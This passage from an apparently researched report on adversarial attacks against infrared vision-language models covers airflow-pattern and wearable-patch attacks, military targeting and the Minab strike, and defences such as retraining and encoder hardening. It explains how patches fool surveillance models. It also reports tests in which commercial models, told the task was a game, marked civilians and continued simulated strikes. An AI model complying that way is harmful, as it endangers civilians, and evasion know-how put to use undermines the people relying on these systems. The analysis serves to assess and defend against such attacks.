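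The attack also counts as successful whenever it changes the model's original label, even if that label was wrong, so a changed answer may be correct. Suppose a model labels 40 of 100 pictures correctly and the pattern changes 48 of its answers. The model could end up with none right if the pattern makes all 40 correct answers wrong, or 88 right if every change corrects a mistake. The real result is surely closer to the first case, but the researchers do not report these models' accuracy before and after the attack, so nobody can calculate it.

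Some of the label changes are trivial. In one example, "grey river" became "river", which counts as a success because the label is different. In other examples, the top label scored barely higher than the rest before the attack, so almost any disturbance could change it. The model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.036 in one picture and "sparse residential" 0.035 in another.

The same problem affects the paper's most striking figure. When the models had to choose the closest of 1,000 captions instead of a scene label, the pattern changed their choice for 94 to 99 per cent of pictures. But even Han and colleagues' best adapted model ranked the right caption first for only 3 per cent of 1,096 SkyScript pictures, so most of the changes probably replaced one wrong caption with another.

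The pattern's effect varied widely by type of scene, although there were few pictures of each type. It changed the surrogate's label for all nine desert pictures and ten of eleven beaches, but for only two of nineteen dense residential areas and one of eight pictures of storage tanks. Repeated roofs and round tanks have strong outlines that a smooth pattern leaves intact, while in a picture of bare desert the swirls may be the most prominent feature.

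### Scene accuracy and the missing 180 pictures

Scene accuracy is a better measure for the generative VLMs because it compares each answer with a label from the dataset. The optimised airflow pattern cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 35.24 to 21.83 per cent, but the hot and cold blocks produced the same score, and the stripes and turbulence produced slightly lower ones. Across all six VLMs, turbulence did a little more damage than the airflow pattern. The optimised pattern therefore seems to have lost the advantage it had on CLIP-style models when used against models that answer in words.

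The results were similar when GPT-4o-mini compared Qwen2.5-VL's answers before and after each disturbance. It scored the airflow pattern 18.0 for damage, fourth out of five, and turbulence 30.1. The researchers then divided the damage by the average pixel change, which put the airflow pattern first. This is reasonable if an attacker wants to stay unnoticed, but the average doesn't reflect how uneven the pattern is. Someone looking at the screen may notice one strong swirl sooner than a slight brightening of the whole picture.

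The attack did much less harm to the VLMs' ability to name objects. The average F1 score, which penalises both objects the model misses and objects it wrongly adds, fell from 26.8 to 24.4, and the scores for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.6 hardly changed. The researchers don't claim that the attack harms object recognition in general. They suggest that small, high-contrast objects remain recognisable under a smooth disturbance, so the attack may not work well for hiding a vehicle.

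The reported scene accuracies don't match the stated sample size. The researchers say they tested 1,000 pictures, which would make every accuracy a multiple of 0.1 per cent, so the reported 35.24 per cent is impossible. All 36 scene accuracies, for six models with and without the five disturbances, fit a whole number of correct answers out of 820. The researchers don't explain what happened to the other 180 pictures.

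The difference matters for one of their claims. Because they made 18 comparisons, they required a *p*-value below 0.05 / 18, or 0.0028. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the pattern had no effect. The table gives the *p*-value recalculated for 820 pictures with the same kind of test.

| Model | Correct before | Correct under attack | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
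| Qwen2.5-VL | 289 | 179 | below 0.00001 |
| InstructBLIP | 194 | 120 | below 0.00001 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 193 | 133 | 0.0002 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 176 | 133 | 0.007 |
| GeoChat | 199 | 159 | 0.017 |
| H2RSVLM | 199 | 167 | 0.058 |

With 1,000 pictures, LLaVA-1.5 would have just passed, at 0.0027. With 820 it fails, so three models meet the paper's own threshold instead of four. This does not show that LLaVA-1.5 is resistant, because the test treats the answers before and after the attack as if they came from different pictures. A paired test would probably be more sensitive, but it would require the answers for each picture, which the paper does not include.

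The captioning results are even weaker evidence. The researchers scored each caption by how much its wording overlapped with a reference caption, but they give no scores for undisturbed pictures, so readers cannot tell whether the disturbances lowered the scores. Each VLM's scores under the five disturbances differ by at most half a point. The published examples include serious errors, such as a caption that describes a dark lake as a city with buildings and a road, but they don't show how often such errors occur.

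### False thermal evidence

The researchers claim that the attack made some models more confident about heat. When they asked each VLM which infrared cues it could see, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose under attack from 86.59 to 94.43 per cent, and InstructBLIP's from 81.1 to 82.9. They attribute this to the models mistaking the swirls for real thermal effects, such as temperature gradients and rising warm air. If so, an operator could receive a wrong answer supported by invented evidence.

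However, the effect does not depend on airflow. Under the four simple disturbances, Qwen2.5-VL scored between 93.9 and 94.1 per cent, and InstructBLIP scored slightly higher than under the airflow pattern. If stripes from a faulty sensor raise the score as much as imitation warm air does, these two models are unlikely to be responding to the shape of the airflow. The other four models' scores fell under every disturbance.

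The wording of the question may account for much of the score. The question listed cues for the models to mention if present, including high contrast, bright structures and dark regions, so a model can score points by repeating the list. Its answer may even be correct, since a disturbance that adds bright and dark areas does create contrast. None of the listed cues is a temperature, so a higher score is not evidence that a model reported heat that wasn't there.

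Models also make unfounded claims about heat even when they are not under attack, which is consistent with the weak thermal grounding described earlier. In *MonoIR-RS*, Han and colleagues asked adapted models what visible evidence supported their interpretation of a scene. A keyword search found words such as "hot" and "temperature" in 33 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's answers and 45 per cent of H2RSVLM's. In *FusionRS*, Han and colleagues found that an unadapted Qwen2.5-VL used infrared vocabulary in 99.6 per cent of ordinary captions, even though the prompt did not ask for it. These are keyword counts, but any claim about real temperatures was unfounded because the images contained no measured heat.

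Disturbances may still increase such claims, and the examples in *AirflowAttack* are a reason to test this. The test would need thermal images with known temperatures, an open question that does not suggest the answer, and a count of false statements with and without the disturbance.

### What warm air would do to a real camera

The researchers added the pattern only to image files, whereas Hu and colleagues tested their wearable patch in front of a camera. The researchers suggest that a physical version is feasible because the pattern has a correlation of 0.89 with natural airflow. But they compared it with a simulated template, so the correlation measures only how closely the pattern resembles the simulation it started from.

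Real warm air would probably add very little brightness. Thermal cameras use bands in which clean air is nearly transparent, and a gas that absorbs little also emits little. To take invented figures, a layer of air that absorbs 1 per cent of the radiation and is 20 degrees warmer than the ground would raise the ground's apparent temperature by about 0.2 degrees, by the equation used earlier for smoke. The airflow pattern's peak corresponds to about 14 degrees in a picture that spans 40. Over long distances, warm air mainly bends the radiation, which makes the picture shimmer and blur. The simple turbulence simulation imitates this better than the airflow pattern does.

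An attacker could instead heat the ground, but would have to cover nearly everything the camera sees. From a height of 81.5 m, the drone camera described earlier views a strip 68 m wide. The pattern would also have to stay in the same position in the picture while the drone moves. It changed 48 per cent of the surrogate's answers when it covered the whole picture, and 35 to 43 per cent when the researchers confined it to one part. They did not report tests in which they shifted or turned it. Even for printed patches, *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* warns that information is inevitably lost between the digital design and the physical object.

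Stripes and sensor drift occur in real thermal cameras without any attacker, so the experiment's results are at least as relevant to ordinary reliability as to security. Simulated versions of these faults changed 28 to 37 per cent of the CLIP-style models' answers on average. The simulated faults were fairly strong, however, and a well-maintained camera should correct most such faults.

### Optimised fog on ordinary aerial photographs

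Attacks on remote-sensing models are older than VLMs. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018) studied attacks on models that label whole images, also without a physical test. Later researchers made their perturbations look like weather. *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object* (2024), for instance, describes artificial clouds that mislead models that pick out the most prominent objects.

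The fog attack in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. The paper tests it on eight conventional classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, using ordinary aerial photographs from two collections. The attack generates natural-looking fog and adjusts its density across each picture until the classifier mislabels it. With access to the model's parameters, it succeeded on average in 97 per cent of cases on one collection and nearly 100 per cent on the other.

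| | *AirflowAttack* | Zhuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Aerial photographs made to look infrared | Ordinary aerial photographs |
| Reuse | One pattern for every picture | New fog for each picture |
| Error counted | Any changed answer | A correct answer that becomes wrong |
| Same disturbance without optimisation | Changes 38.5% of answers | Most models keep over 90% of their normal accuracy |
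| Success on models not used to prepare it | 47% on average | 52% and 84% on average |
| Physical test | No | No |

The fog study has the better controls. Fog of the same strength did little harm before optimisation, so the failures must come mostly from how the attack arranges the fog. The study also left out pictures that the classifier had already mislabelled, which makes the success rate easier to interpret.

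How well the fog attack transfers to other models depends heavily on the pictures. Zhuang and colleagues prepared the fog on three classifiers and tested it on five others. On the larger collection it succeeded 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for the best existing method. On the smaller one the two were practically tied, at 51.6 and 50.6 per cent. The comparison is also uneven because the fog has no perturbation budget and can change a picture far more than conventional attacks are usually allowed to.

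Nobody can arrange real fog this precisely, so this attack also requires access to the image file. The results also cannot be applied directly to thermal cameras, because the simulated fog is whitish, as in a photograph, and has no temperature.

In both studies, some of the wrong labels would be easy to catch. With the airflow pattern, images of a beach, a pond and a golf course were all labelled "tall buildings". *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* points out that remote-sensing images normally come with coordinates, so software could check such a label against a map. A map helps much less with floods, new fires and vehicles, which operators are often looking for.

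## In which uses do these weaknesses matter most?

These weaknesses matter most in military reconnaissance that supplies targets for attack, and next in guarding fences and borders at night. This ranking depends on whether somebody wants to deceive the system, how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly people act on the answer, and whether they have another way to find the mistake. People seldom try to deceive disaster-monitoring systems, so ordinary errors are the bigger worry there.

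| Use | Who might deceive it | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Time before people act | Other ways to find the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance for strikes | An enemy army | A surprise attack, or a weapon that survives | Dead civilians, wasted munitions | Seconds to hours | Radar, other aircraft, analysts, if time allows |
| Guarding a site or border | Intruders and smugglers, but also people fleeing danger | An intruder inside | A wasted patrol, or a wrongful stop | Minutes | Radar, fence sensors, a patrol |
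| Search and rescue | Almost nobody | A death | Time taken from other searches | Minutes to hours | Another flight, phone calls, crews on the ground |
| Wildfire monitoring | Occasionally an arsonist | A fire that spreads | A crew sent for nothing | Minutes to hours | A second infrared band, lookouts, phone calls |

A rescue team can set its system to raise an alarm on weak evidence, because a wasted detour does less harm than a missed survivor. A targeting staff that did the same would put more civilians on its target list, and nobody can undo a strike. Armies therefore have to worry about anything that creates a false target, as well as patterns that hide people, which are the main threat to guards.

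Some decisions are made too quickly to be checked. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes a kind of drone already used in Ukraine. A small vision model on the drone runs on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer and judges in a split second whether something is a target, while the rest of the computing happens in the cloud. The onboard model is probably a detector, so the patch results for VLMs do not apply to it directly, but a VLM in the cloud could still influence where the drone goes.

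### When the ordinary camera shows nothing

The main argument for taking these attacks seriously is that operators rely on infrared most when they are least able to check the model's output. By day, a guard who doubts a thermal picture can compare it with a colour one, but at night or in smoke the colour picture shows little.

This holds well for a site with a single thermal camera and automatic alerts, but much less well if the site also has radar. A pattern of warm and cold squares does not change a radar echo, so the radar would still detect something moving towards the fence. It would not show whether that was an intruder, a guard or a deer, and a person lying still is hard to distinguish from the ground on radar. An opponent can also try to deceive the radar, but that takes separate equipment and skill.

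A near-infrared camera with its own lamp is another check that works in the dark. It records reflected light, so a pattern made only of heat would not appear in its images. Fog can block this camera's view too, but fog that dense also blurs the thermal image and probably any fine pattern in it. The argument is therefore most convincing on clear nights at places with cheap equipment, and in smoke that blocks the other cameras but not the thermal one.

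Trained analysts ought to be the best check on a patch, because they would usually still recognise a person in odd clothing. But many systems exist so that analysts don't have to watch every frame, and analysts may never see a frame that triggers no alert.

### Twenty people in 10,000 frames

A surveillance system that sounds very accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when few frames contain a person. In a hypothetical example, a camera at a fence records 10,000 frames in one night, and 20 of them each show a different person. The system detects 95 per cent of the people and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the empty frames. It therefore finds 19 people and produces about 100 false alarms (1 per cent of 9,980), so only 16 per cent of its roughly 119 alerts show a person.

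If all 20 people wear a patch that works 71 per cent of the time, about the rate for the wearable curved-grid patch indoors, the system finds 5 or 6 of the 19 people it would otherwise have found (19 × 0.29 ≈ 5.5). The table gives other cases for comparison.

| Situation | People found | False alarms | Alerts that show a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| All wear a patch that works 71% of the time | 5.5 | 100 | 5% |
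| All wear a patch made for a different model, which works 17% of the time | 15.8 | 100 | 14% |
| No patches, but warm ground lowers detection to 79% | 15.8 | 100 | 14% |
| No patches, but 20 empty frames contain convincing heated dummies | 19 | 119 | 14% |

The guards would have trouble noticing the 71 per cent patch from the number of alerts, which falls only from 119 to about 105, because chance alone typically moves the nightly number of false alarms up or down by about ten. The 14 or 15 people missed are somewhere among nearly 9,900 frames that raised no alert. Checking 105 alerts for 30 seconds each takes less than an hour, but looking at every other frame for one second would add almost three hours each night.

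People can over-rely on a system by trusting its alerts too readily or by treating the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is there. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to dismiss alerts. In this example, a guard who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 84 per cent of the time on an ordinary night and 95 per cent when the intruders wore patches.

Repeated passes offer only limited help. Suppose the camera gets three looks at each place and the errors are independent. A rule that requires alerts on at least two looks would find 19.9 of the 20 people without patches and cut the false alarms from 100 to about three. With patches, the same rule would find fewer than four people. If one alert were enough, the system would find about 12 of the 20, but the guards would have nearly 300 false alarms to check. A rule chosen to suppress ordinary false alarms can therefore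 make a patch more effective. In practice, the errors are not independent, because the same rock is warm and the person wears the same patch on every pass. A look from another side or from much further away therefore helps more than a third look from the same place.

The 71 per cent figure comes from one classifier, attacked with a patch made for it, at distances of 6 to 11 metres. The example therefore fits a camera at a gate much better than a drone at 80 metres. If an intruder prepared the patch on a different model, it would impair the classifier about as much as a warm evening does.

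### Commercial models asked to find targets

A model can also put civilians in danger when nobody has tampered with the picture. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, describes tests that asked commercial models to find people and military targets in overhead pictures. The company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

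For the first test, the researchers built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armoured vehicles, villagers, journalists, medics and ambulances, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. According to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian computer-security site, a neural network then added terrain detail, video interference and parts of a drone operator's display. The models had to mark every visible military target.

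Every model marked targets at least some of the time. Wilkins (2026) reports in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 6 per cent. When the researchers told the models that the pictures came from a video game, the share rose to 82 per cent for Sonnet and 92 per cent for Astra. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models complied at once and almost all did so once they were told it was a game.

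These percentages measure willingness to help. They include correctly marked tanks, so they are not rates of harm to civilians. Vals AI writes that the models "often targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers", but its key findings give no figure for how often this happened. The researchers did not set out to measure accuracy, and the models never had to decide whether to launch a strike.

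In the second test, the models reported whether a drone's camera showed a person, and each "yes" led to a simulated strike and a picture of the aftermath. Most models continued after seeing casualties. In one sequence GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, and a picture of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in one sequence, but only after eight of its reports had led to strikes, with children and a surrendering soldier among the victims, according to SecurityLab. In one scenario, the share of sequences in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to continue fell from about 90 to 20 per cent when the pictures were redrawn in the style of a computer game, even though the people in them remained recognisable.

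The third test used real satellite pictures from 2024 and 2025 of an elementary school next to a military complex in Minab, Iran. American missiles struck the school in February 2026. A fence had separated the school from the complex for years, and the more detailed pictures showed children in a playground.

| Model | Marked the school as a target | The same, when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
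| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

Each figure rests on 32 trials, so the difference between 69 and 72 per cent is a single trial. The zeros for the three OpenAI models are weak evidence that they recognised the school. If they had, calling the task a game should not have changed what they saw. They may have refused to mark anything in the first condition. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the school in only 6 per cent of trials, which could also reflect either caution or better judgement.

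None of these descriptions mentions a thermal picture, and the study appears to cover visible light only. Thermal pictures might well produce more mistakes of this kind, though nobody has published a test of this. A red cross on an ambulance, the lettering on a press vest and the painted lines of a playground are mostly invisible to a thermal camera. Raised hands would still show if the picture had enough pixels.

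The study's relevance to armed forces is also limited for now. Vals AI, like GovAI, considers general-purpose models too slow and too large for live targeting. Its researchers are more worried that people could use these models to label large amounts of footage and then train smaller targeting models on those labels. The smaller models would then pick up any tendency to mark civilians. Anthropic and OpenAI told TechCrunch they were working on improvements, and Anthropic said the tested uses broke its rules.

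### What AI did at Minab

The real strike on the school is the best-documented recent case in which AI-supported targeting harmed civilians. Two cruise missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound.

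Most of what is known about AI's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System then included it among its recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

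Earlier accounts gave AI a smaller part. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points to human reviewers with outdated information. The earlier and later accounts agree that the original mistake was an old database entry. The later reporting adds that software passed the entry on quickly and that people trusted the result.

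None of this involved deception, and none of the accounts cited here reports that a model misread a picture, thermal or otherwise. But the argument about missing cross-checks assumes that people use the checks they have, and this case counts against that assumption. Clear satellite pictures in visible light showed the school's new walls and separate entrance. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times article, reports that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019 but nobody saw the note. A source quoted by The Intercept (2026) said the normal procedure is to corroborate a target with other intelligence and to examine it, and any civilians there, as close to real time as possible.

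Speed is a likely reason such checks fail. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If a proper review took 20 minutes of one person's time, 1,000 reviews would occupy 14 people around the clock. Staff can prepare some targets long before a war, but that work goes out of date, as it did here. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes.

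Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's findings, that some of the staff had expected Maven to warn them of outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data, and later added a Maven function to review it and flag inconsistencies. If the summary is right, the reviewers relied on Maven to catch an error in the records it used, which their own organisation had failed to update.

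The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). O'Connor compares the strike with the USS *Vincennes*' shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people and involved no AI. Investigators at the time blamed overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

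The evidence from other wars is harder to interpret. Israel has used several AI systems in Gaza at every stage from identifying a target to attacking it, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy institute cep. This doesn't show how many civilian deaths resulted from the software's errors rather than from decisions about whom to attack and how many deaths to accept. No case cited in this section connects an infrared VLM with harm to a civilian.

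AI could also protect civilians. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes systems designed to pause an attack when they detect civilians passing through an area or the symbols on humanitarian sites. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir has demonstrated software that looks for civilians in or near a proposed target. A demonstration is weak evidence of what happens in a war, and Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features. These systems fail when they miss a civilian, so an adversarial patch or a thermal image in which symbols can't be read could undermine them too.

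### Decoys, ordinary errors and fires without an enemy

Optimised attacks may not deserve this much attention. There is no public evidence that an optimised pattern has misled a military image model in the field, while both sides in Ukraine have used decoys for years. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) reports a warning by AI scholars that bad data would put civilians at greater risk and that adversaries could easily game such tools. Minab is a case of bad data.

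In the table above, 20 convincing dummies add 19 false alarms, each of which may waste a missile. Unlike a dummy, an optimised patch could hide a person who has to move. It seems most useful to a small group approaching a known camera at close range, particularly if the group has learned which model is in use.

Ordinary errors are also better documented than attacks. Ukraine received a basic version of Maven in 2022, and Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, says it delivered mixed results. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that language models have entered military use much faster than anyone can test them for real conditions. A researcher quoted by Undark calls military AI systems "brittle and unreliable". A commander should probably address stale records and the unknown error rate on warm evenings before adversarial patches. That order could change if an opponent obtained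 the model, because the opponent could deliberately cause more errors at the moment of an attack.

Most of the attack research is irrelevant to wildfire detection, because there is no adversary unless an arsonist set the fire. Even an arsonist would gain little from an adversarial patch. The heat of a growing fire at 1000 K overwhelms any pattern on a surface, and satellites detect fires by comparing two infrared bands, without a VLM. Most arsonists also care less about hiding the fire briefly than about not being seen near it. An arsonist trying to avoid a drone's thermal camera would face the same difficulties as any other intruder.

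Search and rescue also faces almost no adversaries, but its misses are among the most serious. A system that detects 95 per cent of people would miss one of 20 survivors even when working normally. If warm ground lowers detection to 79 per cent, it would miss about four. The attack research is relevant to these teams mainly where it reveals general fragility, as when simulated stripes and sensor drift changed a third of some models' answers.

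### When surveillance itself does the harm

This report has so far treated successful evasion as a system failure, which is the operator's point of view. If a government uses thermal cameras to follow people home from a banned demonstration, the system does harm when it works, and a garment that defeats it may keep someone out of prison. The same garment would also help a burglar or an infiltrating soldier.

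Thermal cameras give people some anonymity because they show faces poorly and don't show the colours of clothes, but they give less when a government combines sources. Existing models can match a person in an infrared picture with the same person in a colour one, and language models can connect other traces. Anthropic tested several models on 200 tasks that involved linking social media accounts and identifying people in two fictional protest movements. Its Mythos Preview model came closest to the best possible score on linking accounts. The tests used only text, but a state could combine the two methods to find out who was at a night-time protest and whom they know.

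Leaving such systems easy to fool would not reliably protect dissidents. A government can collect pictures of a known pattern on clothing and train its model to look for it, so that the garment marks its wearer as someone with something to hide. Police guards can also spot a strange pattern on a screen. A dissident usually has no access to the government's model and cannot safely test a garment against its cameras, whereas an army or a smuggling network can pay for both. Limits on who may watch whom, and on how long they may keep the pictures, protect even people who don't know that adversarial patches exist.

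Making models harder to fool is not neutral either, because the same improvement helps rescue services, border agencies and secret police, and its seller may have no say in who uses it. People crossing a border at night sometimes want to avoid a surveillance tower and, a few hours later, hope that a helicopter finds them in the desert. Clothing that hid them from the tower's camera might also hide them from the helicopter's.

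## What defences have been tried, and what should be shown before use?

Training a model on a known patch protects it well against that patch, but an attacker who can study the retrained model can make a new patch that usually works. This is the main result so far on defending infrared VLMs, and it comes from a single study. Researchers have tested other defences more thoroughly, but mostly on ordinary photographs or closed-set detectors.

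### Five results for one patch

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of defence on OpenAI CLIP, the classifier that their wearable pattern, UCGP, fooled most often. The first is image repair, in which software replaces the suspect part of a picture with an estimate of what lies underneath. They ran it once without the patch's location and once with it.

The second defence is further training. The researchers pasted randomly shifted and distorted copies of the finished patch onto training pictures of people, then adjusted the classifier with LoRA, the small correction described earlier. They attacked the retrained classifier with the old patch, then with a new one computed against the retrained classifier. The last column below is calculated from the success rates, which are consistent with a test set of 300 pictures.

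| Defence | Attack success rate | People still recognised, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33% | 17 |
| Image repair, location unknown | 45.33% | 164 |
| Image repair, location known | 24.67% | 226 |
| Retraining, old patch | 15.33% | 254 |
| Retraining, recomputed patch | 78.00% | 66 |

The last figure matters most because an opponent can choose the patch after the defender has chosen the model. A camera system may stay in place for years, and a new patch takes far less time to prepare. Recomputing the patch recovered about four-fifths of what the attack had lost to retraining (62.67 of 79 points).

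Not every attacker could expect 78 per cent, though, because recomputing the patch requires the retrained model's embeddings, which an opponent may not be able to get. An opponent might instead make a new patch using the public version of CLIP or a surrogate retrained in a similar way. The study covers neither case, and these are probably the most realistic ones for a system whose model is secret.

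The retraining was also weaker than adversarial training as researchers normally understand it. The usual aim is to minimise

the average, over all training pictures, of the largest *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) that any allowed *δ* can produce

so the training program has to compute new attacks as the model changes. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes this as widely regarded as the most effective defence, particularly because it holds up against adaptive attacks, which an attacker prepares anew with knowledge of the defence. Hu and colleagues' model saw many copies of one finished pattern. The rebound to 78 per cent is therefore good evidence against training on a fixed patch, but weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

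Even the 15.33 per cent figure may make the defence look better than it is. All the retraining pictures had labels containing "person", and the test counted only people whom the model labelled as something else. A model that tended to answer "person" in doubtful cases would do well on this test but might mistake more dogs and warm rocks for people. The recomputed patch succeeded, so the model does not always answer "person", but the study does not report how well the retrained model recognises other things. It also did not test the defences on captions, on questions or in front of the camera.

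Retraining worked better in a similar test on a closed-set detector. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes an infrared patch that succeeded against YOLOv3 in 86.21 per cent of cases. After retraining on five patched pictures for every clean one, the rate fell to 28.16 per cent, and recomputing the patch raised it only to 36.89 per cent. Recomputing therefore reversed 15 per cent of the drop, compared with 79 per cent for UCGP.

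It is unclear why the two results differ so much. The researchers retrained the detector itself rather than a small correction to it, which may have allowed a deeper change. Their second search may also have stopped at a mediocre patch, as the search for UCGP probably did on Meta-CLIP. A better attack could succeed more often, so 36.89 per cent is best read as a minimum. Image repair did worse here than against UCGP, leaving the attack with a success rate of 66.09 per cent.

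### Hardening the image encoder

Ideally, a defence would work against disturbances its designers had never seen. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) sorts existing methods for CLIP into three groups. Adversarial fine-tuning retrains the image encoder, while adversarial prompt tuning adapts the prompts that go with the labels. Test-time defences try to protect the model while it is in use, without further training.

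One method of fine-tuning, FARE, needs no labels. As *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) explains, it trains a new encoder to give a disturbed picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. If *f* is the original encoder and *g* the new one, the aim is to minimise

the largest value of ‖*g*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)‖² over all allowed *δ*

The earlier picture of a walker, in which the gap in cosine similarity between "person" and "vehicle" was 0.02, shows why this helps. If all embeddings have length 1 and a disturbance moves the picture's embedding by a distance *D*, the gap can change by at most

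*D* · √(2 − 2*c*)

where *c* is the cosine between the embeddings of the two labels. With an invented value of 0.9 for *c*, the square root is about 0.45, so "person" stays ahead of "vehicle" as long as *D* is below 0.044. Keeping *D* small blocks the weaker attacks and forces the attacker to make larger changes. There is no guarantee, because training limits *D* only for disturbances like those that the program tried.

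FARE looks convenient for thermal images because it needs no captions, and accurate ones are scarce. But it preserves the original encoder's behaviour on clean images, including its mistakes, so developers would still have to adapt the encoder to infrared first. Research on hardened encoders also usually assumes that an attacker can change each pixel by only a few levels out of 255. Patch attacks have no such limit, and AirflowAttack allowed changes of up to 100 levels but tested no defences.

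A hardened encoder can also protect a generative VLM. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) replaces LLaVA's encoder with hardened versions of CLIP's and then tests the model's captions and answers. Because many VLMs share an encoder, hardening it once could protect several of them. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the training with detailed captions instead of class labels, and reports that such methods need only a few passes through the data. For infrared, the results would depend on the quality of the captions, and many existing ones contain guesses about heat.

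Hardening a model against adversarial attacks can make it worse at other things. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural variation in images, across classification, visual question answering and outlining objects. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Rescue teams would be unwise to accept this trade-off without testing it, because they encounter sun-warmed rocks far more often than adversarial patches. All this work on CLIP concerns visible-light images, so the benefits and drawbacks for thermal images are unknown.

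Hardening the image encoder does not protect against altered text. *Robustness in Both Domains* describes a hardened text encoder as well. In a news-classification test where an attacker could change one character, the new encoder raised accuracy under attack from 44.5 to 63.3 per cent. That is useful against garbled labels, but the test does not show that the encoder would resist a fluent false instruction.

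### Training a detector on the order of warmth

A defence designed for infrared can use facts about heat that a method for photographs ignores. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking of objects by brightness. The brightness of a car or a person changes with the weather, but in most pictures the same one is brighter on average.

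A small patch can't easily reverse this order of brightness. Suppose a person's pixels average 160 and the ground's average 100, on a scale of 0 to 255. A cold patch that covers a tenth of the person and darkens that area by 150 levels is obvious, but it lowers the person's average by only 15, to 145, which is still brighter than the ground.

The method compares the order that follows from the detector's predictions with the true one, using Spearman's rank correlation:

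*ρ* = 1 − 6 · Σ*d*² / [*n* · (*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of object types and *d* is the difference between an object's two ranks. With four types, a perfect match gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and a complete reversal gives −1. The training program uses the result to adjust how heavily detection errors count. It also gives more weight to pairs whose order rarely changes. A person and the ground would presumably count for less in a collection with many pictures taken near thermal crossover, when their order flips.

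Zhao and colleagues tested this defence on three infrared collections and six detectors, against patches and small changes to every pixel, and also against blur and noise. They highlight the result for the detector DINO on thermal driving scenes, where robustness was on average 9.0 per cent better than with the next-best method. They also report better accuracy on undisturbed images, so the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy may be avoidable. Nobody has published the same test with an infrared VLM, and a model that answers in sentences does not produce a simple list of objects to rank.

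### Finding and removing the patch

Software that could find every patch could cover each one or, as in the tests on UCGP, repair the picture. In those tests, the attack's success rate was about 21 percentage points higher when the software had to work without the patch's location, which gives a rough measure of how much failing to find a patch matters. Even with the location, the classifier still mislabelled about a quarter of the people. Covering a patch on someone's chest also removes part of the person from the picture, and a repair is only an estimate of what was there.

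Adversarial patches are harder to tell from ordinary objects in thermal images than in photographs. A strange square of colour on a jacket looks out of place in a photograph, but clothing, engines and buildings often show sharp warm and cold areas in a thermal image. Software that removes anything unusual could erase a small fire, so tests of such a defence should count how many real objects it deletes from images without a patch.

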